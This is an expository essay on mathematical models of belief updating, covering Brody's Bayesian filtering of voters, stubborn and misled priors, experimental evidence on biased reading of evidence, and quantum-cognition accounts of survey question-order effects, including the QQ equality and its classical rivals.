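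On average δ falls, because both voters are learning, but in many runs it first rises slowly. With σ = 0.2, Brody reports that this rise lasts about 40 years in about half of the runs, and that δ typically takes about 100 years to halve. With σ = 2.2 it halves within two years. As usual, speed scales with the square of σ, so an elevenfold increase in σ makes everything happen 121 times faster.

The voters drift apart because they agree slightly at the start, when each gives 3% to options 1, 4 and 5 together. Early news often makes some of these options less plausible, which shifts probability to options 2 and 3, about which the voters disagree. The simulated polarisation is small. Any news multiplies both voters' probabilities by the same likelihoods, so δ can rise from 0.855 to at most 0.870.

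With only two options, the same news cannot push two voters in opposite directions unless they disagree about what it means, for example because one of them thinks its source is wrong more often than right. If they agree, each report adds the same amount to both voters' log-odds, so the difference between their log-odds never changes. If a report favours option 1 by 10 to 1, a voter who gave that option 1% moves to 9%, and one who gave it 99% moves to 99.9%.

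### When the truth has no chance at all

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior, so a prior of zero can never rise, unlike a very small one. With two options, a voter who gives the truth no chance therefore never changes their mind. Brody also considers three options, 1, 2 and 3, where the truth is 2 but the voter rules it out and gives 50% to each of the others. He finds that with σ = 2, the voter soon becomes almost certain of option 1 or option 3, stays there for a while, then switches abruptly to the other, and keeps switching in this way indefinitely.

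The log-odds of option 3 over option 1 are 2σξ(t) − 4σ²t. Since the truth is 2, ξ(t) = 2σt + B(t), and the log-odds reduce to 2σB(t). This is a Brownian motion without drift, so it keeps returning to zero but wanders further and further away between returns. The share of such voters who are more than 90% sure of one of the two false options therefore grows with time, from 58% after 1 unit to 86% after 10 units and 96% after 100.

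The hopping depends on the symmetry of the example. If the truth is x and the voter considers two false options a and b, the log-odds of b against a drift at the rate

½σ²[(x − a)² − (x − b)²].

The drift is zero only if a and b are equally far from the truth. If the third option has the number 3.2 instead of 3, the drift is −0.88 per unit of time and the noise has a typical size of 4.4√t. The voter may switch between the two options for a while, but after 25 units of time the accumulated drift is as large as the typical noise. After that, the voter increasingly settles on option 1, which is nearer to the truth.

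Statisticians have long known the general result. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows that when the model is wrong, belief is eventually confined to a particular set. This set may contain more than one point, and belief may keep moving within it, as the hopping voter illustrates. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows for a very broad class of models that belief gathers around the possibilities closest to the truth among those the prior allows. The paper measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average rate at which the evidence favours the truth over a given alternative. For the voter this rate is ½σ²(x − xᵢ)², so the closest option is the one with the nearest number. The same principle covers the hidden bias in the referendum, which moved the point from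 which voters in effect measured distance.

*Mathematical Politics* proposes using the hopping to detect a "pathological liar", someone who knows the truth and is determined not to admit it. Its example has six options, with option 3 the truth and σ = 5. Somebody who rules out option 3 hops between 2 and 4, but somebody who gives it a 1% chance, as a person with a genuine misunderstanding might, converges on it. Calculated from the log-odds, this takes about a quarter of a unit of time.

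The test would often fail in practice. A liar would not hop if their favourite lie were closer to the truth than any other lie. Someone who had never thought of the truth would hop just as a liar does. The hopping also depends on how the modeller happens to number the options.

Brody writes that only a fresh start, perhaps after a dramatic event, can free a voter from the loop. A voter who kept a record of past convictions would have another way out. A voter who is 99% sure of one option should expect a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the other. Three such reversals in a row should happen about once in a million cases. A voter who has been through three has good reason to suspect that the right answer isn't among the options they are considering.

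### Adding noise to loosen a conviction

Brody proposes confusing tenacious voters to free them from the wrong answer. He would raise the noise in the news without telling anyone, then slowly lower it. He borrows the idea from physics, where heating a material and cooling it slowly can remove defects because the heat shakes atoms out of poor arrangements.

If the noise is four times as large as voters believe, the log-odds of the truth become

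L(t) = L(0) + ½σ²t + 4σB(t).

The drift has not changed, but the fluctuations are four times as large. After one unit of time with σ = 1, 15.3% of the voters who began 99% sure of the false option favour the truth, close to the 15% or so that Brody reports. The share would be about 1 in 50,000 with ordinary noise and 2% with doubled noise.

The same noise also affects voters who are right, and 10.1% of those who began 99% sure of the truth now favour the false option. Noise on this scale therefore moves more convinced voters to the truth than away from it only if more than about 40% of them were wrong to begin with. It also harms undecided voters, 55% of whom favour the truth after one unit, compared with 69% without the noise. Brody acknowledges that the noise can push people the wrong way, but considers some chance of escaping a false belief better than none.

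The benefit is temporary for voters who start with the wrong belief. The next table assumes that the noise is four times its normal size for the first unit of time and normal afterwards.

| Units of time | Misled voters who favour the truth, normal noise | The same, with the burst of noise | Voters first sure of the truth who now favour the error, with the burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 15% | 10% |
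| 5 | 17% | 32% | 6% |
| 10 | 55% | 53% | 3% |
| 20 | 89% | 82% | 0.7% |

The burst brings some conversions forward and delays others. About one misled voter in six ends the first unit of time with odds of more than 3,000 to 1 in favour of the false option, and needs another 16 units on average to return to even odds. After about nine units, the burst has done more harm than good even among the people it was meant to help, so it makes sense only if a decision is due soon.

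Certainty is also less of a trap than the comparison with physics suggests. A defect in a cold material may last forever, because the atoms would have to pass through a less stable arrangement to remove it. Brody describes certainty as a similar trap, since the geometry of his equations shows belief flowing towards states of low uncertainty. But that flow describes what the voter expects, and this voter's expectations are wrong. Given the true answer, the voter's log-odds move towards it at a constant speed from the first day, unless the prior for that answer is exactly zero.

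The method also requires that nobody notice the noise. People might well miss it, since subjects watching moving dots grew more confident when the dots became more volatile. But a government that secretly confuses the public must be sure that it knows the truth. If people find out, they will trust its honest reports less, which lowers the information-flow rate for everybody.

### Whether contrary evidence hardens views

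So far the misled voter has learned slowly, but in the right direction. A famous experiment suggests that real people can do worse. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, showed 48 students, some for and some against the death penalty, two purported studies of whether it deters crime. For each student, one study seemed to confirm their view and the other to contradict it. Both groups found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and both said their original views had grown stronger.

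Brody argues that tenacious Bayesians make such findings easier to reconcile with Bayes' rule, and a strong prior does explain part of the result. Suppose that half of all studies are sound and find the truth 90% of the time, while the other half are so flawed that they are right only 50% of the time. A student who is 90% sure that the death penalty deters crime reads one study on each side. By Bayes' rule, the student should then think there is a 60% chance that the study they agree with is sound, and a 21% chance that the other is. An opponent who is 90% sure of the contrary should reach the opposite judgement. It is reasonable to trust a surprising result less when there are good grounds for the prior.

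But the prior does not explain why the students moved apart, because two equally good studies that point in opposite directions cancel out however strong the prior is. In the same example, the first study raises the supporter's belief from 90% to 95%, and the second brings it back to exactly 90%. The opponent's belief likewise returns to 10%.

Misreading evidence can make a voter surer of a wrong answer. According to Vaccari's review of the literature, Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag proposed in 1999 that people sometimes mistake a report that contradicts their current view for one that supports it, without noticing. If each report is right 60% of the time, a person who holds the wrong view and misreads one in six of the contrary reports will perceive as many reports for that view as against it, and so will stop learning. A person who misreads more than one in six will, on average, become surer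 of the error as evidence accumulates. Without misreading, no prior short of complete certainty can have this effect.

Selective effort is another possible cause. Edwards (1996) describes Lord, Ross and Lepper's explanation that people take agreeable arguments at face value and scrutinise disagreeable ones. Vaccari (2024), in *Belief patterns with information processing*, shows that this can be rational when close reading takes effort. In his example, two people each bet on whether A or B is true, and win 1 if they are right. One starts out 70% sure of A, the other 30%. A report has a headline that is right 60% of the time and details that are right 80% of the time, and reading the details reduces the payoff by 0.1.

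Suppose that the headline favours A and the details favour B. The headline raises the first person's belief in A to 78% and the second's to 39%. The first person stops there, because the details are unlikely to change their bet and they would pay at most 0.02 to read on. The second would pay up to 0.19, so they read the details, and their belief in A falls to 14%. The same report has moved their beliefs apart, although both people followed Bayes' rule. If the first person had read the details, their belief in A would have fallen to 47% and they would have changed their bet.

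Vaccari's mechanism requires a report whose parts conflict and readers who stop early. Lord and colleagues gave their students both studies, so the mechanism applies to their experiment only if the students read the study that supported their own view less carefully.

Later experiments have shown more clearly that people read evidence with bias than that their views harden. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four studies with essays on two controversial issues. Subjects judged the essays with substantial bias, and the subjects' own reports of attitude change showed polarisation on capital punishment. Such reports are weaker evidence than measuring attitudes before and after, because somebody who has just defended a position may feel surer of it without having changed their view.

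*Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) separates two changes that are usually both counted as polarisation, moving from a moderate position to an extreme one and moving from no opinion to a moderate one. Only the first is polarisation in the proper sense. The paper finds that it does occur after people read mixed evidence, but infrequently, and suggests that merely thinking about the topic may cause it. Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments and included an exact replication of the 1979 study in their appendix. They found no evidence that contrary information makes people hold their original view more firmly.

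This fits the filter better than the 1979 result did. If contrary evidence usually moves both sides a little in the same direction, a strong prior may explain much of what looks like stubbornness. It also explains the lower marks people give to unwelcome studies, but it cannot explain the cases of real polarisation, however few.

### Weak evidence, strong evidence and no evidence

Laboratory tasks with known probabilities allow a more direct check on how people update. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) told 500 people that a computer had picked at random one of two decks of cards with different proportions of diamonds and spades. Each person saw one card from the chosen deck and stated how likely each deck was to be the chosen one. By changing the proportions, the experimenters could make the card almost uninformative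 or almost conclusive.

Let S be the strength of the card, meaning the size of the change that it should make to the log-odds. On average people acted as if the strength were

0.88 × S^0.76.

This exaggerates weak evidence and understates strong evidence. A card that should move an undecided person to 51% moves them to about 52%, and one that justifies 95% moves them to only 88%. On average, people judge evidence correctly when it justifies about 64%. Nearly all earlier experiments used stronger evidence than that, which may be why psychologists long thought people mostly underreact.

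Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler explain the error with a filter. People can see which deck the card favours, but they have only a noisy impression of how strongly. They combine this impression with their experience of how strong evidence usually is, just as the traveller combined a message with a prior, which pulls every estimate towards a middling strength. In the simplest version, the exponent 0.76 is the share of the variation in people's impressions that comes from real differences in strength, and the rest is noise. As the theory predicts, the error was larger in people who did worse on a short reasoning test, and it shrank with practice.

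These results do not support a general tendency to cling to priors. In a second experiment with another 500 people, Augenblick and colleagues varied the prior probability of one deck between 25% and 50%. People slightly underweighted the prior, giving it 98% of its proper weight. However, no prior in the experiment was close to 99%, and people don't feel the loyalty to a deck of cards that they do to a political party.

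If voters gave weak daily news twice its proper weight, they would give up a false belief sooner than the filter predicts. Voters who began 99% sure of the false option would on average reach even odds after 4.6 units instead of 9.2, and after two units 18% of them, instead of 0.6%, would favour the truth. But Augenblick and colleagues also found that people react less to several cards shown together than to a single card of the same total strength. The prediction therefore depends heavily on whether a month of news counts as many weak signals or as one strong body of evidence, a distinction the filter does not make.

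The pattern also appears outside card games. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans overreacted to baskets early in a game and underreacted to those near the end, when a basket is stronger evidence of who will win. For betting and options markets, where nobody knows what the correct belief was, Augenblick and colleagues checked whether squared price movements added up to the reduction in uncertainty, as they did for the bond. Prices of options on the American S&P 500 share index moved too much when the payment date was far away, and by the right amount or too little during the last two weeks.

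How people react to information also depends on the question they are asked. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that the same participants underreacted when they inferred a hidden state but overreacted when they forecast outcomes. After reading an article, a voter might therefore adjust too little when asked which candidate is better and too much when asked how the economy will do under that candidate. In a filter, the forecast follows from the belief about X, so both answers would have to move together. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, attribute such differences to limits on attention and mental processing, and their model predicts overreaction when the setting is complex and the signals are noisy.

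People even react to information that has no bearing on the question. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) asked participants which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. Some clues pointed to one suspect. Others were true details of the investigation that were equally likely whichever suspect was guilty, so under Bayes' rule they should not have changed participants' beliefs. One group received these details as part of the story. A second group was told explicitly that there was no new information, and a third solved the same problem with coloured balls from an urn.

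| | Story with irrelevant details | Coloured balls | Story with "no information" messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often people changed their belief after an uninformative signal | 76% | 64% | 62% |
| Average size of the change, in percentage points | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| People whose answers fit a rule of returning to 50% | 37% | 22% | 9% |

Many of these changes took people back to exactly 50%, even when the earlier clues strongly favoured one suspect. This is the opposite of tenacity. If a voter is 99% sure of the wrong option, one irrelevant detail could undo a belief that would otherwise take nine units of honest news to wear down. It could also undo a correct belief. With σ = 1, a person who starts again from 50% once every ten units of time on average will favour the right option only 87% of the time, however long they listen.

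Albertazzi and colleagues point out that a communicator could exploit this without lying, by surrounding the facts with true but useless details that fact-checkers would have no reason to correct. The wider evidence is mixed. Of two older urn experiments they describe, one found that uninformative samples moved judgements towards 50%, while the other found that people largely ignored them. Participants in Albertazzi and colleagues' own experiment had no stake in which suspect was guilty, so it provides little evidence about convictions people have held for years.

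### Choosing friendly sources

Confirmation bias can also mean preferring sources that share one's opinion, and this can be good reasoning because criticism from a friendly source is stronger evidence. Suppose that a voter is 80% sure that candidate A is better. A friendly newspaper always endorses A if A is better, and endorses A half the time if B is better. A hostile newspaper leans towards B in the same way. If the friendly newspaper endorses B, the voter knows that B is better and changes sides, so reading it raises the chance of voting correctly from 80% to 90%. If the hostile newspaper endorses B, the voter is still 67% sure of A, because the newspaper would endorse B half the time even if A were better. Reading it therefore never changes the vote.

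Brody, Friston and colleagues (2026), in *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. They represent two hypotheses and the available sources as angles. A source says yes with probability cos²(½α), where α is the angle between the source and the true hypothesis. The decision maker picks the source that minimises the probability of choosing the wrong hypothesis. If the prior is even, the best source is neutral, and as belief in one hypothesis grows, the best source moves towards that hypothesis.

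If δ is the angle between the two hypotheses, the belief p changes after each report to a new value π that satisfies

π(1 − π) = p(1 − p) cos²(½δ).

The right-hand side does not depend on what the report said, so confidence grows on a fixed schedule, and the latest report alone determines which hypothesis the person favours. With hypotheses 45 degrees apart and an even prior, the person is 95% sure after ten reports. If the eleventh report contradicts them, they become 95% sure of the opposite. A person who follows this rule prefers friendly sources but, unlike a stubborn voter, switches sides completely as soon as one disagrees.

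The probability of error falls exponentially with the number of reports whether the source is chosen freely or fixed, though at about half the rate if the fixed source is neutral. Brody and colleagues emphasise the exponential fall with a free choice, but say that the error falls very slowly with a fixed source. The advantage of a free choice is modest. In the example with 45 degrees, reaching a 1% error takes 21 reports with a free choice of source and just over 30 with the neutral one.

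The result also depends on the sources being incompatible, meaning that reading the same two in a different order would lead to a different belief. Nobody has shown that newspapers are incompatible in this way. Brody and colleagues also assume that every source is honest, and warn that others can exploit a preference for friendly sources. Each endorsement from the friendly newspaper doubles the odds for A, because the reader believes that the newspaper would criticise A half the time if B were better. If it has secretly stopped criticising A, five issues raise the reader's belief in A from 80% to 99%, whichever candidate is better.

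## Survey questions whose order changes the answers

Pollsters have long known that the order of questions can change people's answers. On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought that President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Vice President Al Gore was. Half heard the question about Clinton first, and half heard the one about Gore first.

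| Share answering yes | Asked first | Asked second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore led by 18 points when each man was asked about first and by 3 points when each was asked about second. Both shifts are between two and three times their sampling error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The filtering model has trouble explaining this effect. If Clinton's honesty is a fixed X, respondents answer from a belief they formed from past news, and a question about Gore contains no news about Clinton. Beliefs should change only in response to surprises, so the same share should trust Clinton in both halves of the sample. Yet a pollster can predict that asking about Gore first will raise that share.

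A classical model can explain the order effect by supposing that the first question changes what people remember. A respondent who has just thought about Gore may recall different news stories about the White House when judging Clinton. Wang and Busemeyer (2013), in *A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests*, object that a classical model whose probabilities can depend on question order in any way fits every possible result, and so makes no predictions.

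### Beliefs as directions

Jerome Busemeyer, Zheng Wang and other researchers in the field of quantum cognition start from the probability rules of quantum physics, in which order matters. They borrow only the mathematics and do not claim that the brain is a quantum device.

In their model, a person's belief is an arrow of length 1. In the simplest version, each possible answer is a line through the arrow's starting point, and the lines for yes and no to the same question are at right angles. Answering means dropping the arrow perpendicularly onto the line for that answer, an operation called a projection. The probability of the answer is the squared length of the projection, which equals the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line. Afterwards, the arrow lies along that line, stretched back to length 1.

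In Wang and Busemeyer's two-dimensional example, "yes" for Clinton points east, "no" points north, and "yes" for Gore points north-east, at 45 degrees to both. The respondent's arrow points 33.2 degrees north of east. If asked about Clinton first, the respondent says they trust him with probability cos²(33.2°) = 0.70. The arrow is 11.8 degrees from "yes" for Gore, so if asked about Gore first, the respondent says they trust him with probability cos²(11.8°) = 0.96.

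Now ask about Clinton first. Whatever the answer, the arrow then points east or north, at 45 degrees to "yes" for Gore, so the probability of trusting Gore is

0.70 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.5.

If Gore comes first, the probability of trusting Clinton afterwards is 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 0.5, which is also 0.5, so the 26-point gap disappears. Wang and Busemeyer chose the numbers to reproduce the pattern in the Gallup poll in exaggerated form.

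The probability of answering yes to both questions is 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35 in one order and 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.48 in the other. Projecting onto one line and then the other gives a different length from projecting in the reverse order, so the projections do not commute. Such questions are called incompatible. If the two questions share the same lines, the order makes no difference and ordinary probability applies.

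### A prediction with nothing to fit

Wang and Busemeyer derived a rule that the answers must obey whatever the arrow and the angles are. The probability that a person gives different answers to the two questions is the same in both orders:

P(yes to A, then no to B) + P(no to A, then yes to B) = P(yes to B, then no to A) + P(no to B, then yes to A).

This is called the QQ equality, for "quantum question". It is easy to see in two dimensions. Whether the first answer is yes or no, the chance that the second answer differs is the squared sine of the angle between the two "yes" lines. That angle is the same whichever question is asked first, so the chance is too.

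The general case, with any number of dimensions, needs one line of algebra. Let P and Q be the projections for yes to A and yes to B, so that 1 − P and 1 − Q are the projections for no. If A comes first, the person's arrow determines the probability of two matching answers through the combination

PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP.

Swapping P and Q does not change the right-hand side, so neither the probability of matching answers nor the probability of different answers depends on the order of the questions.

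Among the Gallup respondents who said yes or no to both questions, 22.1% said yes to one and no to the other when the Clinton question came first, and 22.5% did so when the Gore question came first. The share of this group who trusted Gore differed by more than nine points between the two orders.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and on two laboratory experiments. They report strong support for it in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015) list the data in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* and report that 66 of the surveys came from the Pew Research Center and ran between 2001 and 2011. Many asked whether people approved of the president and whether they were satisfied with the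 country.

A single survey is a weak test of whether the two rates of disagreement are equal. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the difference between them has a sampling error of about 2.8 points, so the evidence comes from the large number of surveys. Surveys with no order effect also satisfy the equality automatically.

The collection omits one known failure of the equality. In 1999, Gallup asked whether the baseball players Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. In one order, 34% of respondents answered the two questions differently, compared with 19% in the other. Wang and Busemeyer point out that the interviewers first explained why each player was ineligible, whereas the derivation assumes that only answering the previous question changes a person's belief. The exclusion is fair, but it means that the equality covers only questions asked without new information.

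### News about incompatible questions

The filter deals with new information, and *Quantum formalism for cognitive psychology* (Brody, 2023) combines the two approaches. It represents a belief as an arrow whose component along each option is the square root of that option's probability. Information arrives as signal plus noise, as in the traveller example. The arrow is then updated by the Lüders rule, named after the physicist Gerhart Lüders, which replaces it with the closest arrow that agrees with the observation.

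In practice, each component is multiplied by the square root of the likelihood of the news under that option, and the arrow is then rescaled to length 1. Squaring the new components gives exactly the posterior from Bayes' rule. For a steady flow with σ = 1, the component for option i is proportional to

√pᵢ exp(½xᵢξ(t) − ¼xᵢ²t),

and its square is the traveller's filter. As long as every question and every report share the same set of lines, the quantum version is the ordinary filter in other notation.

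The results differ when the news concerns an incompatible question. Suppose a voter is certain that the answer to X is no. Under Bayes' rule, that certainty can never change. A report then favours yes by 9 to 1 on another question, Y, whose lines are at 45 degrees to those of X. The voter's arrow has components of equal size along the two lines of Y, and the report multiplies the "yes" component by √9 = 3. After rescaling, the arrow has turned, and yes to X has a probability of 20%.

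The report on Y weakens true and false convictions alike, as the burst of noise does, because the calculation never uses the true value of X. Brody sees the effect as a way to rescue people who have ruled out the truth, but a voter who was rightly certain of yes would fall to 80% on hearing the same report. A report that favoured no on Y by 9 to 1 would unsettle both voters just as much.

The filter remains tractable because, with two options, the voter only has to remember the direction of the arrow. But the running total of reports is no longer enough, because the voter must apply reports on X and Y in the order they arrive.

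### Repeating the last answer

The strongest claim for the quantum model was that classical models do not generally predict the equality. Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder (2018), in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, replied with a class of classical models that do predict it, in which people sometimes repeat the choice they have just made.

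Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives a simple version while working out what the test could reveal about language models. With probability r, the respondent repeats the first answer. Otherwise they answer the second question as if nobody had asked the first. If u is the share who trust Clinton when asked first and v the share who trust Gore, the share who trust Gore when asked second is v + r(u − v). The probability of two different answers is

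(1 − r)[u(1 − v) + v(1 − u)],

which stays the same if u and v change places. So the equality holds for every u, v and r, without any quantum mathematics.

A value of r = 0.4 works very well for the Gallup poll. Brody fitted the flat-page quantum model to the same poll, with the arrow 40.5 degrees from the "yes" line for Clinton and 6 degrees between the two "yes" lines.

| Share answering yes | Gallup | Brody's angles | Repeating with r = 0.4 |
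|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton, asked first | 50% | 58% | 50% |
| Gore, asked second | 60% | 58% | 61% |
| Gore, asked first | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Clinton, asked second | 57% | 68% | 57% |

The repetition model is less accurate about how many people answer the two questions differently. It predicts 30%, against about 22% in the poll. Allowing for differences between people easily fixes this. If half the respondents trust Clinton 80% of the time and Gore 95%, and the other half trust them 20% and 41% of the time, the four percentages stay the same and the predicted share who answer differently falls to 20%.

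Simple repetition has a deeper problem, because it always moves the two percentages by equal amounts in opposite directions. In a 1996 Gallup poll, both percentages were higher when their question came second. The share who thought that many or almost all white people disliked black people rose from 42% to 54%, and the share who thought the same of black people's feelings about white people rose from 46% to 56%. Wang and colleagues had considered a repetition model. According to Kang, it predicts order effects proportional to the gap between the two first-position percentages, but the correlation between them in the surveys was only 0.04.

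Kellen and colleagues answer that such rejections can be spurious because they treat all respondents as alike. They report that their class of models accounts for the whole collection about as well as the quantum model does. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* (2021) describes another classical proposal, Costello and Watts's argument that ordinary probability with some added noise is enough to produce order effects. The equality is still a real regularity that any theory has to explain, but it is no longer evidence for the quantum theory in particular.

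### Where the simplest quantum models fail

If each answer is a single line, the angle between two lines fixes the probability of moving from one answer to the other in either direction. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues show that four conditional probabilities must then be equal. For Clinton and Gore they are far apart:

| Among those who first answered | Share giving the same answer to the other question |
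|---|---|
| Yes to Clinton | 92% |
| No to Clinton | 62% |
| Yes to Gore | 74% |
| No to Gore | 89% |

Of the 72 data sets, 65 fail at least one comparison. The other seven show no order effect, so explaining them does not require a quantum model.

Boyer-Kassem and colleagues argue that their test also covers a population in which the angle differs from person to person, but it rules out only a single angle shared by everybody, which is the model people actually draw. Their argument holds for simple averages over people, but a survey's conditional percentages give more weight to those who were more likely to give the first answer. Suppose that half the respondents always trust both Clinton and Gore, while the other half never trust Clinton and trust Gore one time in five. Each person fits a flat page with their own angle. But everyone who says yes to Clinton says yes to Gore, while only 80%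 of those who say no to Clinton say no to Gore, so the group fails the test.

Defenders of the quantum approach usually prefer to represent an answer as a plane or a larger space, since "yes" may cover many reasons for trusting Clinton. These models still satisfy the equality, and the test does not apply to them. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues note that the test would apply again if researchers could find elementary questions whose answers are single lines.

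In *Yes, Prime Minister, question order does matter*, Brody (2024) found a related failure. The pollster Ipsos had asked 2,158 adults leading questions from a British television comedy. After four questions on topics such as teenage crime and discipline in schools, 45% favoured bringing back national service and 38% did not. After four questions on topics such as war and weapons, 48% opposed it and 34% did not. If the model represents each answer by a single line, the largest share cannot rise from one question to the next, because each new percentage is an average of the percentages for the previous question. In the Ipsos poll, the largest share rose from 52% worried about youth unemployment to 81% worried about teenage crime. Brody can fit the data by treating the first question as unrelated to the rest, but only a new survey without that question could justify this.

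The same rule explains the poor fit in the table of Clinton and Gore percentages. On a flat page, if exactly half of a uniform population trusts Clinton, exactly half must trust Gore afterwards.

Brody also concludes that classical probability cannot explain the Ipsos results. This conclusion assumes that the leading questions neither inform people nor remind them of anything, which is doubtful because leading questions are meant to remind people of arguments.

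People's consistency is also hard to explain with projections. Someone who says that Clinton is honest, answers a question about Gore and then hears the Clinton question again will probably repeat the first answer. In the 45-degree example, they would do so only half the time. *Open systems, quantum probability and logic for quantum-like modeling* (2023) says that projections cannot combine order effects with such repetition, and describes more general "quantum instruments" that can. But Kang notes that general quantum measurements may violate the equality, so the wider theory lacks the prediction that made the narrower one testable.

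Yukalov and Yukalova (2026), in *Dynamic probabilistic decision networks*, reject the quantum approach to decisions, although Yukalov earlier helped to develop a quantum theory of decisions. They regard the brain as a classical object and complain that quantum models fit many parameters to the experiments they are supposed to explain. Brody uses the mathematics without assuming a quantum brain, and the equality has no parameters. Their complaint about parameters is stronger against the high-dimensional models that pass the reciprocity test.

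### What there is to be right about

Both sides of this dispute can describe how answers change without settling whether a right answer exists. Brody distinguishes questions that have a correct answer, such as what happened at a past event, from choices that need not have one. When a question has a correct answer, it also matters whether anyone ever learns it.

In an investment, X is the payout, and its date is known. An investor might value a ticket that may pay £100 at £50, then at £57 after answering an irrelevant question. The investor could sell it for £50 and buy it back for £57, losing £7 whatever the ticket pays. Here an order effect is a mistake, and a quantum model of it describes the mistake. Brody suggests regarding behaviour that follows the Lüders rule as rational, but this is hard to accept when money is at stake and the questions provide no new information.

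In an election, the answer is never revealed, but X can still have a definite meaning. In the more detailed election model, voters estimate the candidates' positions, which are facts, but the weights they put on those positions are not estimates. For example, a voter can be wrong about what a candidate would do on taxes, but how much the voter cares about taxes is not an estimate.

Similarly, judging whether Clinton is honest requires a standard of honesty as well as the facts of what he said and did. A respondent who has just thought about Gore may apply a different standard to Clinton without changing their mind about any fact. Gallup's two groups would then have answered slightly different questions, each with its own X, and the poll would not contradict the filter.

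Pollsters often assume that one settled opinion lies behind the answers. Moore, in *Which Administration Is More Culpable for Terrorist Attacks?*, discusses a Gallup poll in which 54% said the Bush administration had not done enough to prevent attacks and 62% said the same of the Clinton administration. From the effect of question order, he infers that Americans may "really" blame both about equally. His inference treats the real opinion as a signal and the order effect as a bias to subtract, just as voters who knew the size of false reports subtracted them. The method works if a real opinion exists, which the poll cannot show.

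Sometimes people probably have no settled preference before they are asked. From 1971 onwards, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied pairs of bets, one with a good chance of a small prize and the other with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. If each bet had a fixed value in a person's mind, that person should rank the two the same way when choosing and when pricing. Psychologists call such preferences constructed, meaning that people form them while answering, using whatever method the question suggests. Wang takes this view of the Gallup poll, and told Inside Science that people put together opinions on complex issues to suit the immediate situation.

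A question can have a correct answer even if people's answers to it are unstable. *Do Surveys Provide Representative or Whimsical Assessments of the Economy*, which uses a Hungarian survey from December 1997, found that people's judgements of the economy shifted considerably within a single interview, and that contradictory cues could change them. The state of the economy was a fact, but the respondents had no settled estimate of it.

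X must mean something else when a preference forms during the choice. Brody's example is a diner deciding between fish and meat. X could be the dish the diner would enjoy more, which is a fact about the future, though the diner will taste only one of them. It could be the choice the diner would reach after unlimited thought, but this exists only if thinking about the dishes in a different order would lead to the same choice. Or X could be whatever the diner is about to order. The probability π is then a psychologist's forecast of an action, and the diner is not estimating anything.

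Under this last reading, the filter's equations can still hold, because if a belief moves unpredictably and ends at 0 or 1, its final value can be treated as the hidden signal, as with the price of a bond. But σ then measures how quickly people make up their minds, and the chance that the current favourite is "right" is only the chance that they will stick with it. Even this reading fails if asking about the wine first makes fish predictably more popular, because in a filter, changes of mind cannot be forecast.
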